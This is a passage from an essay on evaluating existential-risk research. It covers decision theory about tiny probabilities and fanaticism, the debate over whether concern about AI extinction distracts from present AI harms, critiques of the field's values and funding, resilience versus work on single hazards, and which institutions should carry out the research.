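Rejecting fanaticism can also make today's choices depend on the distant past. Many economists avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how much total value can count, so that extra lives matter less as the total rises. But then the importance of saving a life today depends on how many good lives people have already lived, and a charity might need to research ancient Egypt before deciding what to fund. Wilkinson also shows that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a gamble while they are unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, even though they know they would reject it whatever they learned.

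Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions that dismiss a 1% risk, but it is weak evidence about intuitions at 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. His other arguments are harder to dismiss. They show that a tidy theory that rejects fanaticism will have strange consequences, though a funder may find those less strange than handing over the wallet in Pascal's mugging.

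### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the most direct response, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. He argues that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". He also points out that we only live once, so a policy that would benefit us after enough repetitions may never do so.

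Wilkinson replies that moral choices are different because so many people make them that somebody's gamble will eventually succeed. At a probability of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, however, each of the roughly 100 billion people ever born would have to take a billion gambles before we could expect one success. The reply works only if the universe contains vastly more decision-makers than there have been humans, which Wilkinson thinks is plausible.

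Monton's proposal needs a threshold, and where it lies can determine whether a project has any value. If the threshold is one in a million, a project with a 1.1 in a million chance of saving 5 billion people is worth 5,500 expected lives, while one with a 0.9 in a million chance is worth nothing. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable events become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. An official with this threshold would not pay a dollar to eliminate a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction.

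The verdict can also depend on how an analyst groups the outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an engineered pandemic kills billions of people, which is above the threshold. If the analyst instead lists 1,000 possible pathogens separately, each with a 1 in 100 million chance, the official can ignore every one of them, although the total danger is the same.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, discusses a fix called tail discounting, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the two ends, up to a fixed total probability such as 0.01%. This solves the grouping problem. But if humanity already has a 50% chance of extinction, a tiny reduction in that chance falls in the middle of the ranking, so tail discounting gives it as much weight as ordinary expected value does.

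Small risks also add up, so an agency that rounds each one down to zero would miss the total risk. If it approves 10,000 experiments that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them will.

A better reason to round a very small probability down to zero is that no evidence supports the estimate. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that rounding down for this reason is sometimes justified. In Pascal's mugging, for example, Pascal has no evidence that handing over his wallet makes a fantastic reward more likely than keeping it does, so multiplying the reward by a made-up probability does not help him decide.

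### The price of each way out

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of living another 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, and he dies that night.

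Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, the man should accept the whole series of trades. On a timid theory, he may refuse some trade that barely lowers his chance of the payoff, however much it offers. On a non-transitive theory, each trade is an improvement but the whole series is not, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

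Recklessness causes problems beyond the man's death. A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to a guaranteed finite reward of any size. Another problem arises in a famous game in which a coin is tossed until it lands tails and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximises it would rather have a chance to play the game than any prize the game could pay.

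Timidity requires people to be extremely cautious when things are already going well, to let their choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect, and still to take some long shots. It is also hard to remain timid. Many philosophers think people who are unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories by expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who does this, and gives recklessness any credence at all, will end up reckless.

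### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney points out that few real choices are between a certainty and a tiny chance. Extinction already has some probability, and a donation would change it slightly. So under a general rule against fanaticism, some sure improvement would always have to be better than a small enough shift in probability, whatever is at stake. He proves that this rule leads to a circular ranking of options.

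Suppose a funder always values saving one more life for certain above any change that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering, however large the change. The funder will draw one of 1,000 equally likely tickets and save the number of people written on it. At first, that number is 1,001 on every ticket. Someone offers to add 1 to every ticket and then subtract 1,001 from ticket 1. The funder accepts, since there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing that ticket. The next offer adds 1 to every ticket and subtracts 1,001 from ticket 2. After 1,000 such trades, the number on every ticket is 1,000, so the funder is certain to save one person fewer than at the start. If the funder ignores only smaller probabilities, the same loss takes more tickets and more trades.

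Tarsney therefore rejects the rule, but he does not find an equally strong argument that everyone must be fanatical. He instead holds that a rational person may have no settled preference between some long shots and some safe options. They can keep choosing the safe option, as long as they remember their earlier choices and stop before the series leaves them certainly worse off. For example, the funder could have made 999 of the trades and refused the last.

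In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) gives a reason to accept many long shots anyway. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. Hardly anyone thinks it reasonable to choose a dominated option. Neither option dominates in the opening example, because the charity is more likely to save at least one life if it plays safe and more likely to save 10<sup>30</sup> lives if it gambles.

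This can change if we count all the value in the universe, most of which we know very little about. Suppose the total is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 10<sup>12</sup> lives. Saving one more life raises the total to a given level only if it would otherwise have fallen just short, which has a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance. A gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous gain raises the total to that level if the gamble succeeds and the total would otherwise have fallen short by any amount. For a level in the middle of the range, that is a 1 in 2 billion chance, or 500 times as high. For the gamble to do better at every level, our uncertainty must also have long tails, with no sharp minimum or maximum.

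For one distribution of this kind, Wilkinson reports that a large enough gamble dominates if the width of the uncertainty is at least the certain gain divided by the gamble's probability. For a one-in-a-billion gamble against one certain life, the width must be at least a billion lives. For the 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> gamble, it must be at least 10<sup>20</sup> lives. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about life on other planets is wide enough for odds of one in a billion, and probably for much longer odds. We would then have to accept some gambles that look fanatical, but could still refuse the mugger.

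The result is surprising, and it depends on adding up value across the whole universe. A health ministry responsible only for its own citizens has no reason to do that. It is also odd that a donor's choice between malaria nets and pandemic research should depend on how unsure they are about aliens. Wilkinson raises much the same objection using the example of ancient Egypt.

### Pettigrew on risk aversion

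Risk aversion sounds like a reason to prevent catastrophes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that it can have the opposite effect. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life:

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Middling | About 99% | 10<sup>11</sup> |
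| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10<sup>19</sup> |

A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 makes the other three futures slightly more likely, in proportion to their original probabilities. The donation's expected value is about a billion happy years.

Pettigrew then replaces expected value with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. They might use p<sup>1.5</sup> in place of p, the probability of doing at least a certain amount of good. A birdwatcher who did this would be roughly indifferent between seeing 35 new species for certain and a 50% chance of seeing 100, since 0.5<sup>1.5</sup> is about 0.35.

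In Pettigrew's model, the happy future gets a weight of (1 in 100,000)<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future gets 1 − (1 − 1 in 10 million)<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 15 in 100 million, so it counts five times as much despite being 100 times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, and by this measure the added risk of misery outweighs the added chance of happiness. Under this theory, a donation that makes extinction slightly more likely is therefore the better choice.

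Pettigrew adds that even people who enjoy risk should be cautious when they choose for others. He imagines a climber leading seven companions on a rope, three of whom would rather turn back than risk a bad fall. He thinks the leader should turn back, although most of the party would go on. He suggests the same caution should apply to choices about humanity's future, since most people are risk-averse.

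The argument depends heavily on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. With Pettigrew's other figures unchanged, the result reverses if the miserable future has less than about a 1 in 24 million chance, if the exponent is below about 1.4 instead of 1.5, or if the happy future is about three times as good as the miserable one is bad. Nobody knows any of these numbers that precisely. A donor with an exponent of 1.5 can also avoid the conclusion by spending part of the money on making a good future more likely, but Pettigrew finds that this is not enough for people who are much more risk-averse.

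Pettigrew does not ask anyone to redirect their donations, and says he does not know what to conclude. Many readers will take the result as evidence against one of his premises, such as the premise that moral choices should reflect individual attitudes to risk. For someone who counts only people alive today, the billion-year futures no longer count, mass death is usually the worst outcome left, and risk aversion again favours preventing it.

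### Which probability is tiny

Whether hazard research resembles the mugging depends on which probability one means. People easily confuse the chance of the catastrophe, the amount by which a whole field could lower it, and the amount by which one centre or donor could. The $50 million centre from the cost-benefit calculation, which removes 0.6% of a 1 in 1,000 risk, shows the difference. We also assume that the whole field could remove a tenth of the risk, and that a donor's share of the effect equals their share of the budget.

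| Quantity | Probability |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe happens | 1 in 1,000 |
| The whole field prevents it | 1 in 10,000 |
| The centre prevents it | 1 in 170,000 |
| A $5,000 donation prevents it | 1 in 1.7 billion |

The first figure is about the same as an average American's chance of dying in a car accident in the next ten years, which is large enough that people buy life insurance and airbags against it. The forecasters' estimates for extinction caused by AI, 0.4% and 3%, are higher. But a research centre is less reliable than insurance, which pays out when a house burns down. The centre will probably fail to prevent the catastrophe it studies, like a safety device that works only occasionally.

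*Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with seat belts and helmets. It agrees that wearing them is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. A person who always wears a seat belt is guarding against the combined risk of a lifetime of journeys.

A voter's position is closer to the donor's. Tarsney notes that a voter's candidate usually already has a reasonable chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 330 million people. The vote is then worth $3,300 to the country in expectation, which easily justifies spending an hour on it. Few people would call that voter a fanatic. But research may not prevent a catastrophe however much of it is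 done, whereas enough votes are certain to decide an election.

### Judging small contributions together

Suppose 10,000 people are each considering giving $5,000 to the centre. If they all ignore chances below one in a million, none of them will give. A single donor considering the same $50 million total would see a 1 in 170,000 chance, which is above that cutoff, and might well give. The decision should not depend on how many people the money comes from, so it is reasonable to judge contributions to the same project together.

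However, pooling the money does not make success likely. The 10,000 donations together still have only a 1 in 170,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Seat belts reliably save lives because people make billions of separate journeys, and some belts are bound to matter. The donations, by contrast, all depend on the same research, so they all fail if the hazard is not real or officials ignore the findings. Pooling does not help the mugger's argument either, since handing over everyone's wallets would still bring only a negligible chance of a reward.

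People can also choose the group to suit their conclusion. A centre's supporters might judge it together with the whole field, or with all charitable giving, which certainly does some good. The sensible group is the set of contributions that depend on one another, which here is the centre's budget. Even then, a donor has to ask what the next $5,000 would add. If the centre already has all the researchers it can use, the money may add nothing, however valuable the centre is.

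### A way to test the case

A funder can often avoid the dispute about fanaticism by recalculating the case, counting only people alive today and leaving out any catastrophe whose probability is below, say, one in a million. The funder should add up the probabilities of similar scenarios before applying this limit, so that listing pathogens separately does not exclude pandemics. The limit should apply to the probability of the hazard rather than to a donor's effect on it, because a small donor's effect on almost anything is tiny. If the project still does better than the alternatives, the case for it does not depend on fanaticism.

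Counting only living people also limits the number of lives a gamble could save to about 8 billion, so a gamble with less than a 1 in 8 billion chance of success can't have a higher expected value than saving one life for certain. With that limit, the gamble that opened this section saves less than a ten-billionth of a life in expectation.

The $50 million centre passes this test under the original guesses if acting on its findings costs little, but under the lower guesses it does worse than the best charities.

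If a project fails, the funder can lift one restriction at a time to see why. Refuges fail because of the first restriction, so the dispute about them is over whose lives count. By contrast, the Brookhaven collider's risk of causing vacuum decay, with a ceiling of 2 in 10<sup>36</sup>, hardly matters for people alive today. But if 10<sup>52</sup> future lives are at stake, even a billionth of that probability would mean 20 million expected deaths. Only a fanatic would have to treat that as a reason to close the collider, and a funder can reject that reasoning without giving up the centre.

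## Weighing present harms, and asking who decides

A research centre that passes the test for fanaticism may still face two objections that have little to do with probability. The first is that people whom technology is harming today have a better claim to the money and attention. The second is that a few researchers and donors have no right to decide which catastrophes matter, or what everyone else should give up to avoid them.

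### The distraction claim

The first objection, that concern about future AI distracts from present harms, predates ChatGPT. Baum (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Sarah Myers West, who manages the AI Now Institute, a policy institute in New York, says in *OpenAI's chief scientist helped to create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety* that a focus on future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon". She would rather tackle systems that leak private information or reinforce the biases in their training data. Nature's editors made much the same complaint in 2023.

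The claim is most persuasive when it concerns lawmakers. Suppose a parliament passes one AI law in five years and writes it for machines that don't exist yet. Companies can easily support such a law because it doesn't affect their current products. Meanwhile, a biased program keeps denying people loans, and they can't get those years back. These people also tend to have less influence than those who fund research on extinction.

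The harm from diverting money to research depends on how that money would otherwise have been used. The example centre costs $50 million, which could save 10,000 people through the best health charities at $5,000 per life. Under the original guesses about its research, the centre averts 30,000 expected deaths, so it does more good than those charities would have done even if all its money is taken from them. Under the lower guesses it averts about 1,100, so it does more good than it displaces only if less than about 11% of its money would have gone to the charities and the rest would have achieved nothing. Both estimates of deaths averted leave out the cost of acting on the findings. Money that a donor would otherwise have spent on a yacht easily meets this condition, but money from a health ministry probably does not.

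### What the survey experiments found

The best evidence on distraction is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject matter would differ between the items.

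Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The items about existential risk did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about immediate harms, compared with the control group, was much less consistent:

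| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on ten-point scales, neither significant after correction |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | No significant change in capability, likelihood or impact after correction |

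The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% level, three or four would look significant by chance. The fall in perceived impact in May is the only real sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, and did not reappear in the larger experiment a month later. In that experiment, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

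This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline distracts people from present harms, but much weaker evidence about budgets and legislation, which the experiments did not test. A participant could give every harm a high rating, but a committee that spends three of its ten days of hearings on extinction has only seven left for everything else. The participants also read only five short items, whereas officials and editors have heard about extinction for years. Hoes made a suitably limited claim when she told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

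Talk of extinction may also be too weak to distract many people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that campaigns based on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They find that concern about AI rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear an AI catastrophe have a selfish reason to take present harms seriously, since those harms draw the public to the subject.

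### Early rules and shared remedies

Some researchers deny that the two sets of concerns compete. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the supposed disconnect a mistake and argue that research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Anyone who worries about the distant future should therefore care about today's rules. People working on immediate problems could in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who look further ahead.

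Laws are a plausible example because they are hard to change. Nicolas Moës, who has advised European officials on AI, says in the Future of Life Institute's *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* that the first legislation to pass will probably "shape the box in which future legislation can evolve". If the first law required companies to report serious failures to a regulator, the regulator might begin by investigating hiring software that rejects women. It would then already have the staff and legal powers to investigate a far more dangerous failure.

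This reasoning also supports the critics. If early laws are hard to change, a first law that covers only the most powerful future systems could leave ordinary products unregulated for a long time. Some remedies also address only present harms, such as testing hiring software for bias, or only catastrophic ones, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to keep people from making pathogens. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh give a good reason to look for shared remedies and fund them first, but a funder will still have to choose among the rest.

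People can support the same remedy without agreeing on why it is a good idea. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from law, and propose it as a basis for cooperation on AI policy. Such an agreement works for a reporting rule, but it would probably fail for a proposal to halt research, because the two sides would have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is before they could agree on what to give up.

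### Whose values define the risk

The best-known criticism of the field's values came from researchers within it. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). They objected to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for people to become, or give rise to, enhanced beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total wellbeing, including by creating more happy beings. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now.

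In a revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that these beliefs are built into the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe include permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the highest feasible level of technology. By this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and as equals for another billion years without major technological progress. Most people would find it very odd to put that in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

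Later definitions refer to the loss of humanity's "potential" without saying what the potential is for. Ord hopes humanity will first make itself safe and then take time to decide what future it wants, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell what threatens our potential until we know what it is. They think the vaguer wording may even be worse than Bostrom's definition, because readers can easily spot the values in his and disagree with them.

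Ord's plan works for the hazards that nearly everyone wants to avoid, as Cremer and Kemp partly concede. Someone who wants to settle space and someone who wants a quiet agrarian life both have reason to fear an engineered plague. They disagree about stagnation, and about any safety measure that makes one of their futures harder to reach.

Cremer and Kemp therefore propose studying how likely extinction and global catastrophes are separately from how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. This would prevent some confusion. For example, journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, although it also includes futures in which people survive. A centre could avoid this by estimating the chance that a hazard kills 5 billion people by a certain date, and readers could then apply their own values.

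The separation can't be complete, because somebody has to decide which probabilities are worth estimating, and how much priority refuges deserve, for example, depends on whose lives count. Cremer and Kemp accept that some questions need both kinds of study. They ask researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, which takes little effort and is hard to object to.

### A small field with a few rich donors

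Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field's values are rare. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are only a fraction of those. Of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who responded to a 2007 survey, 90% were men. Neither survey was about people who study existential risk, so both are weak evidence about them. Cremer and Kemp's description of where those people work is more relevant. They say most are at a few elite universities, and in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

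Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view can still be correct. Their complaint is also a weaker objection to arguments that count only people alive today, such as Shulman and Thornley's, since hardly anyone is indifferent to dying in a pandemic. The complaint matters more for the choice between hazards, where a group of similar people may all overlook the same thing.

The money comes from an even smaller group. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up the foundation Open Philanthropy. By December 2021, according to the first version of the paper, it had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and $196 million to work on risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million and sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Several of these donors made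 their fortunes in technology, the source of most of the hazards in question.

Heavy dependence on rich donors makes it hard to know how much weight to give agreement within the field, though these donors may choose good projects and few others were willing to pay in the early years. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw in an argument, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.03%. If they all miss the same flaws because they avoid criticising ideas that the same foundation likes, the chance is 20%, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than one reviewer's opinion.

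Cremer has said that some senior researchers tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely for fear that it would offend funders, though she did not know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill responded by offering to help fund such criticism. His offer was welcome, but it left the critics dependent on the goodwill of the people they were criticising. Several funders who disagree with each other would protect critics better, although one of them may pay for work that the others have good reason to think dangerous.

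### When the response is the danger

Fear of extinction can also justify terrible policies. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered what it would take to survive a technology that made mass destruction easy. One possibility was that everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials would watch for signs of danger and send drones or police. Cremer and Kemp object that the militaries, governments and large firms that would run such a system are also the main creators of dangerous technology. They see little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

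Bostrom's argument is conditional, and someone can discuss what a dreadful invention would require without wanting it to happen. But officials may ignore the condition. Cremer and Kemp point to the nuclear arms race, during which the American president gained sole authority to launch a nuclear attack and secrecy spread through the military. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that emergency powers reliably save lives.

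Suppose worldwide surveillance would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, but create a 1% risk of permanent dictatorship. The added risk is twice as large as the reduction, so anyone who thinks such a dictatorship is more than half as bad as extinction should reject the surveillance.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to think more about giving up dangerous technologies. Their example is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses and seems to have curtailed further research. Ord and others prefer to speed up protective technologies, but Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear why that would be easier than a ban. One answer is that a laboratory can build a vaccine without anyone else's consent, whereas a ban fails if a single capable country ignores it. But the mirror-life warning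 suggests that scientists will sometimes give up a technology if asked early enough, so a centre should at least consider the option.

### Democratic control and its limits

Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is democracy, through a more varied group of researchers, surveys of people's hopes for the future, and citizens' assemblies to deliberate about it. They want policy recommendations to go through these assemblies and wait for the approval of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risks. *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, which Kemp co-wrote with Kohler, Rockstrom and others, proposes the same for assessments of catastrophic climate change.

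The proposal rests partly on fairness and partly on the claim that large, varied groups make better decisions. Cremer and Kemp cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model and simulations to show that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group whose members are each more capable. The problem-solvers in the model all search for the best solution to the same problem, so the result supports hiring researchers from different disciplines more than it supports asking voters to judge the safety of a laboratory.

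Cremer and Kemp also argue that voters restrain extreme policies. Hardly any electorate would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a glorious future, though techno-utopian calculations could justify it. Cremer and Kemp add that democracies avoid famines and fight fewer wars, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have backed far-reaching measures.

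However, people who haven't been born can't vote, and living citizens who discount the future heavily may reject precautions that mostly benefit their great-grandchildren. An assembly in one country also doesn't represent the foreigners whom its decisions put at risk. Some information is too dangerous to give to a large assembly, but the assembly can decide how much risk is acceptable while a smaller group with security clearance checks the details. It could also give a few members the job of arguing for future generations, although nobody could check whether they had guessed those generations' wishes correctly.

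Democratic approval matters more as a proposal becomes more coercive. A centre shouldn't need a public vote to investigate a strange hazard, because that would restore the reputation trap, with voters instead of colleagues judging which topics are respectable. If it recommends spending public money, elected officials should decide. If it recommends surveillance or a ban on a widely used technology, the people affected should have a say before the measure takes effect, and a way to reverse it afterwards.

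### Resilience as an alternative

Some critics object to studying hazards one at a time. Price cites a Washington Post article in which sceptics accuse people who fear AI of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Cremer and Kemp point out that specialists in natural disasters also study exposure (who is in harm's way) and vulnerability (why the hazard would hurt them). A moderate volcanic eruption beside a vital shipping route or data cable could do more damage than a larger one elsewhere.

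Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply a similar idea to AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making the models behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central. The paper builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a separate species.

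They give no figures to show that resilience is neglected, and they are launching a research organisation that will work on it. Interest is growing. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that British searches for the term rose by 4,500% in a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is about 75 times Open Philanthropy's combined 2021 totals, though it probably covers other aims too. But the commitment doesn't show that working defences are in place. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

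Whether resilience is the better investment depends on how many hazards it covers. Shulman and Thornley's inputs imply that the risk of a global catastrophe this decade is about 1.05% from AI, 0.51% from full-scale nuclear war and 0.30% from engineered pandemics, or 1.86% in total if we simply add them. A programme that removes a tenth of the pandemic risk lowers the total by 0.03 percentage points. Resilience that helps equally against all three hazards would match that by removing only 1.6% of each risk. A programme that removes a tenth of the AI risk lowers the total by 0.105 points, so to match it, resilience would have to remove 5.6% of all three risks, or 13% of the other two if it did nothing against AI.

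Resilience is most useful when different disasters cause the same kind of damage. Food that people can grow with little sunlight would help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, and people can develop it without knowing which will happen. Resilience also offers some protection from hazards that nobody has thought of. If it stops a global catastrophe from becoming permanent, it reduces existential risk even when prevention fails.

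Work on a single hazard is better than general preparation when prevention is cheap or recovery is impossible. It makes more sense to find an asteroid and push it aside than to prepare every country for the impact. No amount of stored food would help against vacuum decay, and it would help little if mirror bacteria were killing crops and people everywhere. Someone has to understand each of these hazards in time to stop it.

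"Resilience" can also be so vague that any project qualifies. Willy De Backer complains in *Resilience without limits* (2026) that the word lets a society talk about loss without saying what it will lose. He describes the European Commission's 2025 advice that households keep enough supplies for 72 hours. Three days of food and water is sensible preparation for a flood or a power cut, but would be almost no help through several years of failed harvests. A resilience plan should therefore specify how large a shock it is meant to withstand, and for how long. Working that out takes research on particular hazards, so most funders will want to support both resilience and hazard research.

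### Questions to put to a proposal

A decision-maker should first ask what the project would displace, and expect a specific answer. A university might lose a post in public health, or a ministry might postpone a law on products that are already hurting people. If the proposers say the money is entirely new, they should be able to explain why the donor would not have given it to anything else useful. The decision-maker should also ask whether a small change to the project would help people now. For example, a disease-monitoring system for engineered pathogens could also look for ordinary influenza.

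The next question is whose values set the aims. The proposers should say which outcomes they are trying to prevent, whether they count people who don't yet exist, and which of their priorities would change if they left those people out. They should also name their largest donors and give an example of a conclusion those donors would dislike but the project would still publish. Someone who rejects the proposers' ethics may still find most of the work worthwhile and offer to fund only that part.

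Finally, the decision-maker should ask who can stop the project, and what would happen if they did. For a literature review, the usual academic oversight is enough. For a dangerous experiment, someone independent of the project and its donors should be able to halt it. If the project might lead to emergency powers, the law that grants them should include an expiry date, because a government that has grown used to such powers is unlikely to add one later.

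## Choosing an institution and judging its results

A funder satisfied with the answers still has to choose who will do the work. Universities, companies and government agencies already employ millions of researchers, so anyone proposing a new institution should explain why those people would not study the hazard anyway.

### Why ordinary research might miss a hazard

Safety from a worldwide catastrophe is a global public good: it protects everyone, including people who did not pay for it. Suppose a study costs $20 million and lowers a risk by an amount worth $1 billion to the world. A country that gets 1% of the benefit gains only $10 million, so its government may refuse to pay, although the world would gain 50 times the cost. Donors or groups of countries therefore have a reason to pay, but they could give the same money to an existing department, so this argument does not justify creating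 an institute.

Many hazards also don't fit within a single academic department. The philosopher Adrian Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, gives the example of an extreme solar flare, which he says would kill the half a million or so people in flight, knock out all satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer. Astronomers can study the flare, but they can't say how badly trade, health care and politics would suffer. Researchers who work together across fields to find out may harm their careers, because the best-regarded journals in each field mostly publish work on that field's core questions.

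Young scientists can't easily risk a project that might fail. Currie cites a survey of more than 5,000 of them in which three-quarters intended to stay in science, but only three or four in a hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. Funders also struggle to tell whether a project failed because it was bold or because the researcher was idle, so the safest choice is a project that is sure to produce something.

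### Currie's case for a more adventurous science

Currie, who worked at CSER when he wrote the paper, compares research to a search through possible answers. In a cold search, people work methodically through the answers closest to what they already believe, while in a hot search they jump to distant ones. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and guesses 9 is searching coldly. 11 is also logically possible, since the list could be 1 followed by the odd primes.

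Following the philosopher Kyle Stanford, Currie argues that modern science has become steadily more cautious. When science became a profession, researchers came to depend on their colleagues' approval. After the Second World War, governments began to award grants through peer review, which favours projects whose goals applicants can state in advance. Senior scientists in large laboratories then had another reason for caution, since their junior staff can lose their jobs if an unusual project fails.

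Currie accepts that caution often makes science productive. But he thinks a cautious approach is poorly suited to existential risks, because they are mostly unprecedented, they involve many interacting systems, and nobody has a complete list of them. He calls a science well adapted if its incentives suit the problem it studies, and concludes that the incentives do not suit the study of existential risk.

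This argument supports changing incentives more strongly than it supports founding any particular institute. Currie leaves the choice of remedies mostly to others, though he mentions grants for exploratory research and journals that publish any sound result, whether or not it is interesting. He also points out that cautious researchers can explore widely as a group if they start from different places. Five small teams with different training might therefore make more discoveries than one large centre whose staff all have similar training.

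Hot searching also stops being useful once people understand a hazard well. NASA found the large asteroids through a cold search, scanning the sky methodically, and a more imaginative approach would have missed some.

### The case for existing disciplines

Some researchers prefer to work through science's existing institutions. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Sundaram (2023) asks whether top-down governance is the only way to control dangerous research. Many of the alternatives depend on scientists governing themselves, and Sundaram suggests areas where existential risk researchers could work with these scientists.

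Experience partly supports this approach. Physicists reviewed the safety of the colliders, and a temporary panel of scientists issued the mirror-life warning. People inside a discipline know the subject, and their colleagues listen to them. But they may also want their own work to continue. The objection to how the collider physicists had presented their figures came from Kent, who was not on the safety panels.

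A dedicated body is probably most useful early on, before the question belongs to an established discipline. According to Sandberg, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract other researchers and move on. In its closing statement, the institute said that AI companies, government agencies and specialised centres now pursue subjects that a single philosophy department once barely sustained. If so, the institute succeeded by its own standard, but the founders of a new general centre would have to explain what those organisations are still missing.

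### Two university centres

A university can give an odd subject respectability, students, and colleagues in other departments. It also controls whom a centre may hire and how it may spend its money.

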